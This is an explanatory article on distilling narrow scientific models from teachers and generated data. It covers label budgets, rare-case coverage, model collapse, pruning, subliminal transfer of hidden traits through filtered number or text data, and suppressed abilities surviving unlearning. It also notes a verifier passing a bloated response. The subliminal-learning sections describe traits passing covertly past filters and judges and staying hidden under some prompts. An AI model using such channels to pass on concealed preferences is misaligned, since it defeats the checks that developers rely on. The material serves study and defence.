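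A check can also cover only part of the text the student learns from. In *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026), the verifier extracted and ran the program in each response, but the student trained on the whole response. One accepted response contained a correct program followed by unrelated code for Android phones and was 6,945 tokens long, while a clean solution to the same task took 114 tokens.

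### Where to spend a small set of real labels

Most of the real training labels should usually go to the teacher, as in the cycle that Dong and colleagues built. Compared with fine-tuning the student directly on the same DFT calculations, this cycle cut the student's force error by 19 to 48 percent across three materials. All three students trained through the teacher completed one-nanosecond simulations, while all three trained directly became unstable.

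Which structures are labelled also matters. In *Full-data accuracy with fewer labels for training and fine-tuning machine-learning force fields* (2026), a model of water and ice needed only 100 additional labelled structures, selected using its own uncertainty, to match the accuracy of one trained on 3,955.

A few labels that are far more accurate than the teacher can be more useful for training the student than for training the teacher. *Non-covalent Interactions at cm$^{-1}$ Accuracy* (2026) distilled a general force field into a student for helium and benzene, then fine-tuned the student on coupled-cluster calculations. The choice of teacher still had a strong effect on the student's accuracy before fine-tuning.

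A developer also needs some trusted labels to measure the check's pass rates. If the check passes a fraction $m$ of all generated answers, the generator's accuracy is

$$a=\frac{m-w}{r-w}$$

In the hard cases above, 27.5 percent of answers pass, so the estimated share of correct answers is $(0.275-0.20)/(0.95-0.20)$, or 10 percent. Counting every passing answer as correct would give 27.5 percent. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses such pass rates in its estimates, and Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set to find the mistakes that judges share.

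The developer should set aside the test labels before using any others, because testing the student on labels already used to train the teacher or tune the filter can make it look better than it is. Even a small test is informative. If 60 randomly chosen accepted labels all prove correct, the error rate is probably below 5 percent, since a rate of 5 percent would produce a sample with no errors less than one time in 20. Easy and hard cases need separate samples, because the overall error rate can be low even when the rate for hard cases is high.

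Test labels also have to be more accurate than the student. If the test labels have independent errors of 33.2 meV/Å, as in ANI-1x, a student with a true error of 10 meV/Å would appear to have an error of 34.7 meV/Å. Halving its true error would reduce the measured error only to 33.6 meV/Å.

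## Missing cases, low diversity and repeated training on generated data

A student model learns little about cases that the generator never produces, even if the labels in its training data are accurate. The rarest cases are the most likely to be missing. Coverage means how much of the range of cases that arise in use is represented in the training data.

### How easily a rare case goes missing

If a phenomenon occurs with frequency $q$, the probability that $n$ independent samples contain no example of it is

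$$(1-q)^n\approx e^{-nq}$$

If a phenomenon has a natural frequency of 1 in 10,000, the probability that 10,000 samples drawn at that frequency contain no examples of it is 0.37. If the generator produces the phenomenon half as often, the probability rises to 0.61. A 95 percent chance of getting at least one example requires about 30,000 samples at the natural frequency and 60,000 at half of it. If the generator cannot produce the phenomenon at all, as when a simulator leaves out strong gusts of wind, generating more samples does not help.

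Many rare cases are combinations of fairly common properties. If four independent properties each occur in one case in ten, all four occur together in one case in 10,000. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) notes that rare regions become harder to cover with synthetic samples as the number of dimensions grows.

Rare cases often decide a scientific result. A chemical reaction passes through high-energy arrangements of atoms that take up a tiny part of a simulation. The metallic-hydrogen student model failed at densities missing from its training data. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* that much of the diagnostic value of a medical record lies in rare diseases and unusual symptoms. Failures on such cases barely change the average error. If a model's error is 1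 on ordinary cases and 50 on a case that occurs once in 10,000, its average error is about 1.005.

### Why generators produce too few rare cases

Most generators learn by minimising log loss (likelihood training). A perfect model would give every case its true frequency, but slightly underestimating the frequency of a rare case barely raises the loss. If a phenomenon occurs in 1 in 10,000 cases and the model gives it a probability of 1 in 20,000, the average loss rises by only about 0.00002. A model with limited capacity can reduce its loss more by improving on common cases.

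Developers also often sample at a low temperature to get cleaner output, which makes rare cases even rarer. Temperatures below 1 exaggerate the differences between probabilities, whereas the high temperatures used in distillation even them out. If one outcome has a probability of 99 percent and another 1 percent, a temperature of 0.5 squares both and rescales them to sum to 1, which reduces the rarer one to about 1 in 9,800. Methods that search for the most probable text have a similar effect. *ForTIFAI* (2025) points out that these methods would over-represent common text even if the model were perfect.

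Preference training adjusts a language model towards answers that people rate highly, but does not reward it for matching how often different answers occur in the world. Researchers have treated language models' answers as a simulated population and compared the variety of concepts in them. Preference-trained models showed less variety than models without that training, and none matched the variety found among people. A social scientist who generates survey answers this way would probably get too few unusual views.

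Filtering further reduces the number of difficult cases, even when it removes only examples with wrong labels. The loss is greater when the check also rejects good examples, as happens in protein design.

### What is missing from generated proteins

Protein designers call a generated backbone designable if it passes a refolding test. In *Assessing Generative Model Coverage of Protein Structures with SHAPES* (2025), Lu, Liu and colleagues proposed eight sequences for each backbone, predicted the structure of each sequence, and passed the backbone if at least one prediction came within 2 ångströms of the original. When they applied the folding test to CATH, an expert-curated collection of known protein domains, 43.7 percent of the domains failed even with their natural sequences. The failure rate depends on the details of the test, since 87.2 percent of experimental structures passed the version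 in *Out of Many, One* (2024), which introduced the generator Genie 2. Under either version, a developer who keeps only designable structures discards some shapes that exist in nature.

Lu and colleagues then compared five generators with CATH, using about 65,000 structures from each of four and 22,000 from the fifth. All five produced too few structures rich in loops and beta sheets (flat arrangements of neighbouring strands). The underrepresented structures included many enzyme domains, as well as natural structures that pass the designability test, such as immunoglobulins, the family that includes antibodies. Some metal-binding motifs were absent from nearly every generator's output.

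Another experiment suggests that some of this loss comes from favouring designability. Lu and colleagues added noise to structures from one generator and used a second generator, RFdiffusion, to remove it. More of the resulting structures passed the test, but they had fewer loops, which are hard to design and predict, yet many proteins need them to function. *Out of Many, One* suggests that the high frequency of helices in the training data and low-temperature sampling are also causes.

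Raising the temperature makes the output more varied, but the added structures may be unlike anything in nature. At a higher temperature, RFdiffusion's output became visibly more diverse but matched natural proteins less well. Diversity and coverage therefore need to be measured separately.

A common measure of coverage is the Fréchet distance. A trained network turns each structure into a list of numbers, and the distance compares the averages and spreads of those numbers in the generated and real sets. With one number per structure, it is

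$$d^2=(\mu_g-\mu_r)^2+(\sigma_g-\sigma_r)^2$$

where $\mu$ is the mean, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and $g$ and $r$ stand for generated and real. *Protein FID* uses a distance of this kind to compare three generators with natural proteins. For scale, it also measures structures that AlphaFold 3 predicted for natural proteins without alignments. The best generator was about 1.5 times as far from natural proteins as these predictions were, and the worst about 23 times.

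The Fréchet distance can barely change when a small group is missing from the data. If a group with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 lies five standard deviations from the mean, removing it changes the distance by only about 0.001 standard deviations. A developer who cares about that group therefore has to count it directly.

Class counts can also hide the loss of typical examples. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, repeatedly retrained a generator of clothing and accessory images on a mixture of real images and its own output. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the share of typical bags had fallen to 57 percent of its original value. Images of other items had changed enough for the classifier to label them as bags, which kept the count up.

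### Training repeatedly on generated data

Small losses can add up when each model trains on the previous model's output. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls this decline model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare cases. In late collapse, its output barely resembles the original data and often has much less variety.

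Sampling alone can cause this, even if every model fits its training data perfectly. A case with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 has a 37 percent chance of being absent from the first set of 10,000 samples. If it is absent and the next model reproduces exactly the frequencies in that set, the case can never return.

The same happens with continuous data. Suppose the data follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. In each round, a developer draws $n$ samples from the current model and fits a new normal distribution by maximum likelihood. The new variance $\hat\sigma^2$ is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean, $\bar x$. This is slightly too small on average, because the samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one:

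$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2]=\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_j-\mu)^2-n(\bar x-\mu)^2\Big]=\frac{1}{n}\big(n\sigma^2-\sigma^2\big)=\Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)\sigma^2$$

The second step holds because the variance of $\bar x$ is $\sigma^2/n$. After $t$ rounds, the expected variance is $(1-1/n)^t\sigma^2$. With 100 samples per round, it shrinks by 1 percent per round, so after 100 rounds it is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 percent, of its original value. A few runs with large variances raise this average, and a typical run ends at about 13 percent.

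Rare values disappear much faster than the variance shrinks. About 1 in 370 real samples lie at least three standard deviations from the mean. If the mean has not moved, values that far from it occur about once in 1.4 million samples once the variance has fallen to 37 percent of its original value.

Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ keeps the variance correct on average but does not prevent collapse. Each round then multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a percentage fall outweighs a rise of the same percentage. For example, a 50 percent rise followed by a 50 percent fall leaves 75 percent of the original variance. Shumailov and colleagues prove that even with this correction, the variance tends to zero, while the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit.

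The researchers also fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small language model, on Wikipedia text and used each version's output to train the next. The models lost some accuracy but still learned part of the task. Later versions produced more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some text that it would almost never have produced. When the researchers kept a random 10 percent of the original data in each round, the models lost only a little accuracy. The researchers generated the text with beam search, which favours probable sequences, so the search method as well as sampling error could have narrowed the output.

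He and colleagues found larger losses in medical data. They trained a series of models to write reports on real chest X-rays, with each model learning only from its predecessor's reports. Over four rounds, the share of reports that described nothing wrong despite a serious condition rose from 13 to 40 percent, so using real X-rays did not prevent this decline. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because the preprint gives conflicting figures for collapsed lung. In one analysis the detection rate falls to 30 percent, while in another the model reports the condition in 95 percent of images.

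### Replacing real data or adding to it

In the normal-distribution example, each round throws away all earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping the original data and adding each new generated set to them. For linear regression, they could calculate the expected error exactly:

$$E_{\text{replace}}=c\,n,\qquad E_{\text{add}}=c\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}\le \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,c\approx 1.64\,c$$

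Here $n$ is the number of models trained so far, and $c$ is the error of the first model, which learned from real data alone. When data accumulate, the set added in round $i$ is $1/i$ of the total, so its noise contributes $1/i^2$ to the squared error.

| Models trained | Error when replacing data | Error when adding data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

Experiments with language models and with a generator of three-dimensional shapes for drug molecules gave similar results. Test error rose when generated data replaced the earlier data, but stayed steady or fell when the two were combined. Larger replacement sets slowed the rise but did not stop it, so the benefit of keeping the earlier data did not come only from having more data. With images of faces, the error still rose slowly when data accumulated, and the generator lost details such as glasses.

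Researchers disagreed about what such results mean because they defined collapse differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some require the error to grow without limit, others count any increase compared with real data, and others concern the loss of variety or of rare cases. In one experiment with generated faces, a measure of error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One group of researchers called this collapse, and another cited it as evidence that adding data prevents collapse. The regression result can be disputed in the same way, because the error rises but never exceeds 1.64 times its starting value, and the formula does not measure the loss of rare cases.

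Schaeffer and colleagues consider the most dramatic predictions unrealistic because developers do not delete all real data before training a new model. In the simplest theory, the number of rounds before total collapse is proportional to the number of samples, so models trained on trillions of words are unlikely to reach it. A scientific project with a few hundred examples has much less protection. Schaeffer and colleagues still expect future models to lose some rare cases, though they cannot say how many or how fast.

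Later work has not found a share of real data that is safe in every case. *Context Collapse* (2026) strengthens the regression result by proving that replacing data makes the error grow without limit in practically every run, not just on average. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), a diffusion model drifted when each round's training set contained 10 percent fresh real data but remained stable with 90 percent. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that cutting the denoising process short by itself causes drift under repeated training. The share a project needs therefore depends on the model, the sampling method and the cases that matter.

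Developers may be able to estimate the risk without running every round. Zhang and colleagues used separate single-round experiments to forecast how likely a generator was to lose most of a rare group's typical members within six rounds. The forecasts were off by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points for nine of ten small models, and by 16 points for the tenth, a diffusion model that drifted from round to round.

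### A single transfer from teacher to student

Most narrow scientific models learn from a teacher once and never train on their own output. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) shows mathematically that a model trained only on another model's output need not collapse if that other model learns only from stable sources. The small water models are in this position, since their general teacher was fixed before they began training.

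A single transfer is like the first synthetic round of a replacement experiment. Errors cannot accumulate over many rounds, but that one round can still cause most of the loss. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' test on drug molecules, nearly all the loss came in the first synthetic round. When He and colleagues trained GPT-2, an older language model, on clinical notes, one round reduced the number of different medical terms from 656 to 464. The total number of different words fell by only 4 percent, so measuring overall vocabulary alone would not have revealed most of the loss in medical terms.

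With thousands of examples, how the data are selected matters more than random sampling error. Refitting a normal distribution to 10,000 samples reduces its variance by 0.01 percent on average. Sampling from the distribution once at a temperature of 0.5 halves the variance, which would take about 69 rounds of refitting with 100 samples each. A developer who transfers knowledge once therefore has more reason to worry about the temperature and filters than about model collapse.

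The consequences also depend on what the student model predicts. A model that generates proteins learns how common each kind is, so a narrow training set makes its output narrow too. A force field learns the energy of each structure, not how often it occurs, so if a structure is missing from the training data, the model's energy prediction for it is unconstrained.

Protein structure prediction involves repeated transfers from one model to the next, such as from AlphaFold 2 to Boltz-1 and then to Boltz-2. But the developers kept experimental structures in the training data, so the process is closer to adding generated data to those structures than to replacing them.

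### Putting rare cases back

Stratified generation sets a quota for each known kind of case. If a developer reserves a tenth of 10,000 examples for a phenomenon with a natural frequency of 1 in 10,000, the student trains on 1,000 examples of it instead of about one. A student that predicts probabilities may overestimate the phenomenon's probability as a result. Weighting each example by its natural share divided by its generated share, which is 0.001 for examples of this phenomenon, corrects this. A force field usually needs no such correction, because the energy of a structure does not depend on how common the structure is.

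Developers can measure the effect by comparing errors separately for each kind of case. The overall average is not enough, because balanced reaction data from Grandjean and colleagues helped with rare reactions even where it lowered the overall score. Stratified generation requires developers to know which kinds of case exist and have a teacher that labels them correctly.

Active learning can find useful cases without a list of categories. A developer trains several models, runs them on unlabelled candidates and measures how much they disagree:

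$$u(x)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(f_k(x)-\bar f(x)\big)^2$$

Here $f_k(x)$ is the prediction of model $k$ for candidate $x$, and $\bar f(x)$ is the average of the $K$ predictions. The developer obtains reference labels for the candidates with the highest disagreement $u$, adds them to the training data and repeats the process. Suppose 20 of 10,000 candidates are of a rare kind. A random selection of 100 has an 18 percent chance of including any of them, while a selection based on disagreement could include all 20 if the models disagree strongly about them.

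A proper test compares this method with labelling the same number of randomly chosen cases, using a fixed set of real cases to evaluate both. The method fails when all the models make the same mistake, as the copies of one general force field often did on liquid and glassy aluminium oxide. It also cannot select a case that is missing from the candidates, so the generator still has to produce a wide range of them.

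Keeping real data in the mixture is the most direct protection in repeated training. In work on radiology reports, He and colleagues tested this over four rounds. Perplexity, which is lower when a model gives real text a higher probability, was about 5.4 before any training on generated text.

| Real share of training data | Perplexity on real reports after four rounds |
|---|---|
| None | 211.5 |
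| 25% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 6.8 |
| 75% | 6.2 |

Perplexity and vocabulary can lead to opposite conclusions about the same remedy. A quarter of real data prevented most of the increase in perplexity, but the model's generated reports contained only 43 different words, compared with 62 for the model trained without real data. Filtering, which kept generated reports close to real ones and favoured unusual real reports, raised the count to 93, out of an original vocabulary of several thousand words.

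Making the generated set up to five times larger did not help, and the perplexity was 346.6. The results without real data varied too much to prove that more generated text does harm.

### Testing on real cases from other groups

A student model trained on generated data should be tested on real cases, but a randomly chosen test set is usually too easy. Suppose a dataset has 100 protein families with ten members each, and a developer randomly sets aside a tenth of the proteins for testing. Almost every test protein will have a relative in the training set, so the student can do well by recognising families. Setting aside ten whole families instead would test whether the student can handle a new family.

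For small molecules, the equivalent is to hold out whole chemical families, such as all molecules that share a central ring system. As with any test labels, the developer should set these groups aside before generating data. The teacher's training data should also exclude them, which is why Ahdritz and colleagues left AlphaFold 2's predictions out of their small-sample experiments.

Developers often do not know exactly what a general model trained on, but they can test on measurements published after its training cutoff, as Jumper and colleagues did with newer protein structures. Many new structures resemble old ones, so the strictest tests split the data by protein family as well as by date.

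Rare cases also need their own test sets. A random test set of 10,000 cases will contain about one example of a phenomenon that occurs in 1 of every 10,000 cases, which is too few to measure an error rate. Developers have to collect such cases deliberately and report results on them separately.

Generated test data cannot replace real test data. In one comparison by He and colleagues, a model trained for four rounds without real data had a perplexity of 1.08 on its own reports, close to the minimum of 1, but 211.5 on real reports.

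## Does the student learn only what was wanted?

Tests on real cases from the target domain show how well a student does its job, but not whether it is narrow. Narrowness raises two further questions: whether a network can learn a specialised skill from examples of that skill alone, and whether a student trained on a teacher's outputs also picks up the teacher's other skills and habits.

### Learning a skill from narrow data alone

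The strongest models in most domains are general ones, and developers usually make specialised language models by fine-tuning these general models. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) used an artificial task to test whether broad training is sometimes necessary. The task is based on parity, which is 1 if a set of bits contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise.

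Each input starts with control bits, which switch subtasks on or off, followed by task bits. Every subtask uses its own fixed positions among the task bits, and the network has to learn these positions from examples. If several subtasks are on, the answer is the parity of all their bits. Suppose subtask A uses the first and fourth task bits, subtask B uses the second and third, and the task bits are 1011. If both subtasks are on, the answer is 1, because the four bits contain an odd number of 1s.

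| Control bits | Subtasks switched on | Bits that count | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 01 | B | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 11 | A and B | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1 |

The composite answer in the last row also follows from the two simple ones. It is 0 when they match and 1 when they differ.

In the main experiment, each of four subtasks used four of 64 task bits, so the composite task was the parity of 16 bits. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 small networks on equal numbers of examples of the four subtasks and the composite task, and 27 learned the composite task within two billion examples. When they trained 40 networks on the composite task alone, none learned it from the same number of examples. The successful networks typically needed no more than 200 million examples, of which a fifth, or 40 million, were composite, while the networks trained on the composite task alone failed with 50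 times as many composite examples.

Parity is hard to learn directly because a nearly correct solution does no better than chance. If a network uses only 15 of the 16 relevant bits, the missing bit changes the answer half the time. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. A network that has learned the simple subtasks only has to combine their four answers. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the network's first layer computes these answers and the second combines them. In support of this, only 19 of 40 networks with a single hidden layer learned the composite task, and those that did took much longer.

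The researchers call the task "fairly contrived" and do not know whether real tasks show effects as strong. Many narrow models, including AlphaFold 2 and AlphaGeometry, do well without broad training. But a developer who generates training data can guard against the problem with little extra work, because a program that produces hard problems can usually produce their simpler parts too. AlphaGeometry's results fit the advice to include those parts, since it did worse when its training set left out the ordinary deductions.

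### Pruning, distillation and training from scratch

A developer who already has a general model can also prune it, removing the parts that seem to matter least for the target domain. For each part $g$, such as a neuron with its connections, Michaud and colleagues calculate the score

$$s_g=\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta)-L(\theta_{-g})\big]\Big|$$

where $L(\theta)$ is the loss of the full model on an example from the domain, and $L(\theta_{-g})$ is the loss without that part. They remove the parts with the lowest scores, then train the smaller model on the domain to repair the damage. For large models, they estimate the scores from gradients instead of removing each part in turn.

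One study compared pruning with distillation and with training from scratch on two narrow tasks. One task was to recognise the even digits in MNIST. The general model had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons and an accuracy of 98.7 percent, and each small model had to reach 97 percent. At a given size, pruned models needed fewer training examples than distilled models or models trained from scratch. Pruning could also produce smaller models, because the other methods did not consistently reach 97 percent with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

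The other task was to predict the next token in Python code. The researchers pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, and compared it with fresh models trained on the code alone or distilled from the larger Llama-3.1-8B. Pruning again needed much less data to reach a given loss. However, a pruned model keeps weights from the general model's long and expensive training, while the fresh models started from random weights. The result therefore applies to someone who already has a suitable general model. Michaud and colleagues call it tentative, partly because they did not tune the training settings for each model size.

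Pruning also keeps the general model's basic design. Gardner and colleagues made their water models faster partly by switching to a different kind of network with a shorter cut-off distance, which pruning alone would not have allowed.

The Python experiment does not show that pruning made the model narrow. After the repair training, models with randomly chosen parts removed did about as well as models with the lowest-scoring parts removed. The general model apparently has no separate set of Python neurons to keep, or at least none that can be found with this score. The researchers also did not test what the digit and Python models could still do outside their domains, so a pruned Python model might still write passable French.

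Networks trained on the parity task give some idea of what could remain. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two families of subtasks, then pruned them to keep only one. In many cases, part of the other family's skill survived even the heaviest pruning that the wanted skill could tolerate. The result varied from network to network. Skills separated better when the researchers first trained the network on the wanted task with an added penalty:

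$$R(\theta)=\sum_g\sqrt{\sum_{i\in g}\theta_i^2}$$

The penalty adds up the sizes of all the parts, so training shrinks whole parts towards zero unless the wanted task needs them. After this training, the unwanted skill was gone at every level of pruning. In the Python experiment, the penalty slightly worsened the model's predictions, and plain pruning followed by repair was more efficient.

Whether such separation can work for large models depends on what makes them general. If a model's ability consists of many specialised mechanisms, a developer could in principle keep only the relevant ones. If the ability comes from one general procedure, Michaud and colleagues expect that it may be hard to make narrow models as strong as general ones.

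### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In July 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data unrelated to that trait. Distillation may therefore not avoid leftover skills, even though the student trains only on examples the developer has chosen.

In their best-known experiment, the teacher is a language model with a system prompt (standing instructions that precede each request) telling it that it loves owls. The researchers ask it to continue lists of numbers and discard any reply containing anything but numbers. They fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, without the system prompt. The student and the teacher start as copies of the same model. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names owls more often than it did before fine-tuning.

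*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues' filter removed 23 to 38 percent of the number data, and that each student trained on 10,000 of the remaining examples. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers. It was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 but inconsistent in open models. In Qwen2.5-7B, preferences for only some animals transferred. Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student came from the same model or from models with closely matched behaviour.

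In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model whose prompt said that it loved cats. One student named the cat as its favourite animal 87 percent of the time, while another, trained on the same lists by a different method, did so 3 percent of the time.

### Why a shared starting model matters

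Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that start from the same weights as the teacher. Let $\Delta$ be the small change in the weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let $J$ be the table of derivatives of the model's outputs on the training inputs with respect to its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student minimises the squared difference between the two, its first training step is $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

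$$\Delta^{\top}\big(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\big)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student does not move away from the teacher, whatever the training inputs are. It moves towards the teacher whenever the teacher's change affects the outputs. If the teacher acquired its trait through a small training step, the student's step strengthens the same trait.

Suppose a model has two weights, $u$ and $v$, which both start at 0. Its number output is $u+v$ and its preference for owls is $u$. Owl training raises the teacher's $u$ to 1, which also raises its number output to 1. A student with the same starting weights trains only to match that number output. Training changes both weights equally and ends with each at 0.5, so the student's preference for owls also rises to 0.5. If the preference for owls were $u-v$ instead, the same training would leave it at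 0.

The theorem covers only the first small step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps need not stay aligned once the teacher has moved far from the shared starting point. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tracked the alignment through a full training run. They gave a digit classifier three extra outputs with no assigned meaning and trained a teacher on MNIST in the usual way. They then trained a student with the same initial weights to match only the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise.

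Although the student had trained on no digits or digit labels, it classified 55 percent of the test digits correctly on average, where guessing would give about 10 percent. Accuracy ranged from 26 to 76 percent over 100 runs. The student's training steps pointed towards better digit recognition 78 percent of the time. The alignment was tiny, with an average cosine of 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction. But removing the aligned part of each step reduced accuracy to 10 percent, and the student still matched the extra outputs just as well. This remedy requires knowing the trait in advance. A more practical one, which holds the student close to its starting behaviour early in training, lowered accuracy only to 49 percent.

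A language model's trait may correspond to something simple inside it. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, compared a model's internal activations with and without the animal prompt and averaged the difference:

$$v=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h(\text{animal prompt},x)-h(\text{neutral prompt},x)\big]$$

Adding the vector $v$ to the original model's activations $h$ at one point in the network largely reproduces the effect of the prompt. The student's activations shifted in much the same direction during training on numbers, and undoing that shift removed more than half of its preference for the animal. When an animal's vector did not change the original model's answers, the preference for that animal did not transfer to students either. Different models represent concepts along different directions, which would explain why transfer between them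 is weak.

### How far the replications agree

The replications disagree about which training methods allow the effect. Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes the original weights $W_0$ and adds a restricted update:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The matrix $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ has only $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. For a $1{,}000 \times 1{,}000$ weight matrix, an update of rank $r=1$ has 2,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million.

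In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng and colleagues attribute the weak transfer at low ranks to poorly chosen learning rates. Once they tuned the learning rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. The 87 percent result came from a rank-1 update, and the 3 percent result came from training all the weights.

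High-rank updates also acquired the preference when penalties kept the weights small or when training used a larger number of distinct examples. Repeating a small set of examples did not have the same effect. Feng and colleagues suggest that low ranks, weight penalties and more distinct examples all favour simple solutions, and that adopting the teacher's preference is a simpler way to match its numbers than learning their detailed pattern. This is awkward for developers, who use low ranks and weight penalties partly to stop fine-tuning from changing a model too much.

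Transfer does not require low-rank updates, however. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) observed it when they trained all the weights of a small language model, Pythia-160M. They also tested whether teacher and student need the same starting point. In the table, a student counts as showing transfer if it was more likely to name the target animal than every control student was. The last column gives the median increase in that probability among those students, in percentage points.

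| Teacher and student | Students showing transfer | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

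Every row is well above chance, so a shared start is not necessary, but transfer is far stronger within one model. In the OLMo family, transfer was also strongest within the same model, but sharing only the initial weights gave no clear advantage over sharing nothing. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

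The signal in the numbers can be crude. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the frequencies the teacher had used to begin its lists. The random lists kept 40 to 92 percent of the transfer in Pythia but 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. In earlier experiments with larger models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so the form of the signal seems to vary between models.

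Using different models for teacher and student offers less protection when the student learns from soft labels. Tang and colleagues let the student write ordinary text and trained it to match the teacher's probabilities for every next token. A preference for bears then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In the comparison of Pythia models with different starting weights and data, transfer was not consistently stronger when student and teacher shared a model. The training text contained no animal names, but the teacher's probabilities covered every possible next word, including "bear". When the researchers left animal names out of the loss in one version of the method, transfer dropped sharply, and between two Pythia models of different sizes it almost vanished. Much of the transfer therefore came from information explicit in the labels, as it did when Hinton and colleagues'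 student learned to recognise threes from soft labels on other digits.

A trait can also stay hidden during testing. In one experiment by Nief and colleagues, students mentioned wolves in 50 percent of answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 13 percent without a system prompt. Vo and colleagues trained chains of ten students, each a fresh copy of the same model that learned from the previous student's numbers. The share of answers mentioning owls fell from 100 percent for the first teachers to 55.6 percent after one transfer and 21.1 percent after ten, while the original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. The researchers picked two of the three chains because more of the output from those chains' teachers passed the number filter, so the trait might fade faster in other chains.

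When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt, the tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls altogether, but their internal activations were still shifted in the teachers' direction for every question. A developer who checks a student under only one prompt could therefore miss a trait that appears under another.

### What this means for a scientific student

None of these experiments used a force field or a protein model, so any conclusion about either is an inference. The risk depends largely on how the student is initialized.

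A student that starts as a copy of the teacher already has all the teacher's skills and traits, and training on a narrow domain may leave many of them in place. The same is true of a pruned model.

Teacher and student can also be separate copies of one general model. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a general force field on data with faulty labels and uses it to label water structures. A second copy of the original force field then trains on those labels. According to the theorem, its first training steps would move it towards the faulty teacher in general. Although it trained only on water, it might therefore acquire some of the teacher's errors on metals, which a test on water would not reveal.

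Gardner and colleagues' water students started from random weights and had a different design from their teacher, so the theorem does not apply to them. Starting from random weights gives some protection against inheriting traits unrelated to the labels, but not against errors in the labels, such as the excessive density that the battery-electrolyte students inherited. Training this way also takes more data than pruning, if the results for digits and Python hold more widely.

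Generated scientific text needs more caution, because ordinary language can carry hints that lists of numbers cannot. Feng and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which a teacher model that strongly favoured something, such as the United Kingdom, answered everyday requests. A set of rules and a judge model removed every answer that seemed to refer to the favoured subject, but student models still acquired the preference, including students from other model families. Later checks found faint traces of the preference that human readers and language models could often detect. A teacher biased towards one theory or kind of treatment might pass on that bias in the same way, even if the developer removes every passage that mentions the theory or treatment.

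### Removing an ability before the transfer

Developers can also use distillation to deliberately avoid passing on an ability. They can first suppress it by editing the trained model, which is called unlearning. The edited model may behave as if the ability were gone while its weights still contain most of what the ability requires. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether a new student would inherit the suppressed ability.

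The researchers first trained a language model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another of the same design on English alone. They then trained two students to match the English-only model's outputs, one starting from the bilingual model and the other from random weights. Both students ended up with almost the same outputs as the English-only model, but in later tests the one that started from the bilingual model regained Korean far more quickly. The other student was about as slow to learn Korean as the English-only model. The researchers found the same pattern with arithmetic, where the wanted skills were addition and subtraction and the unwanted ones were multiplication and division. Two models can therefore give almost identical answers and still differ greatly in what they retain.

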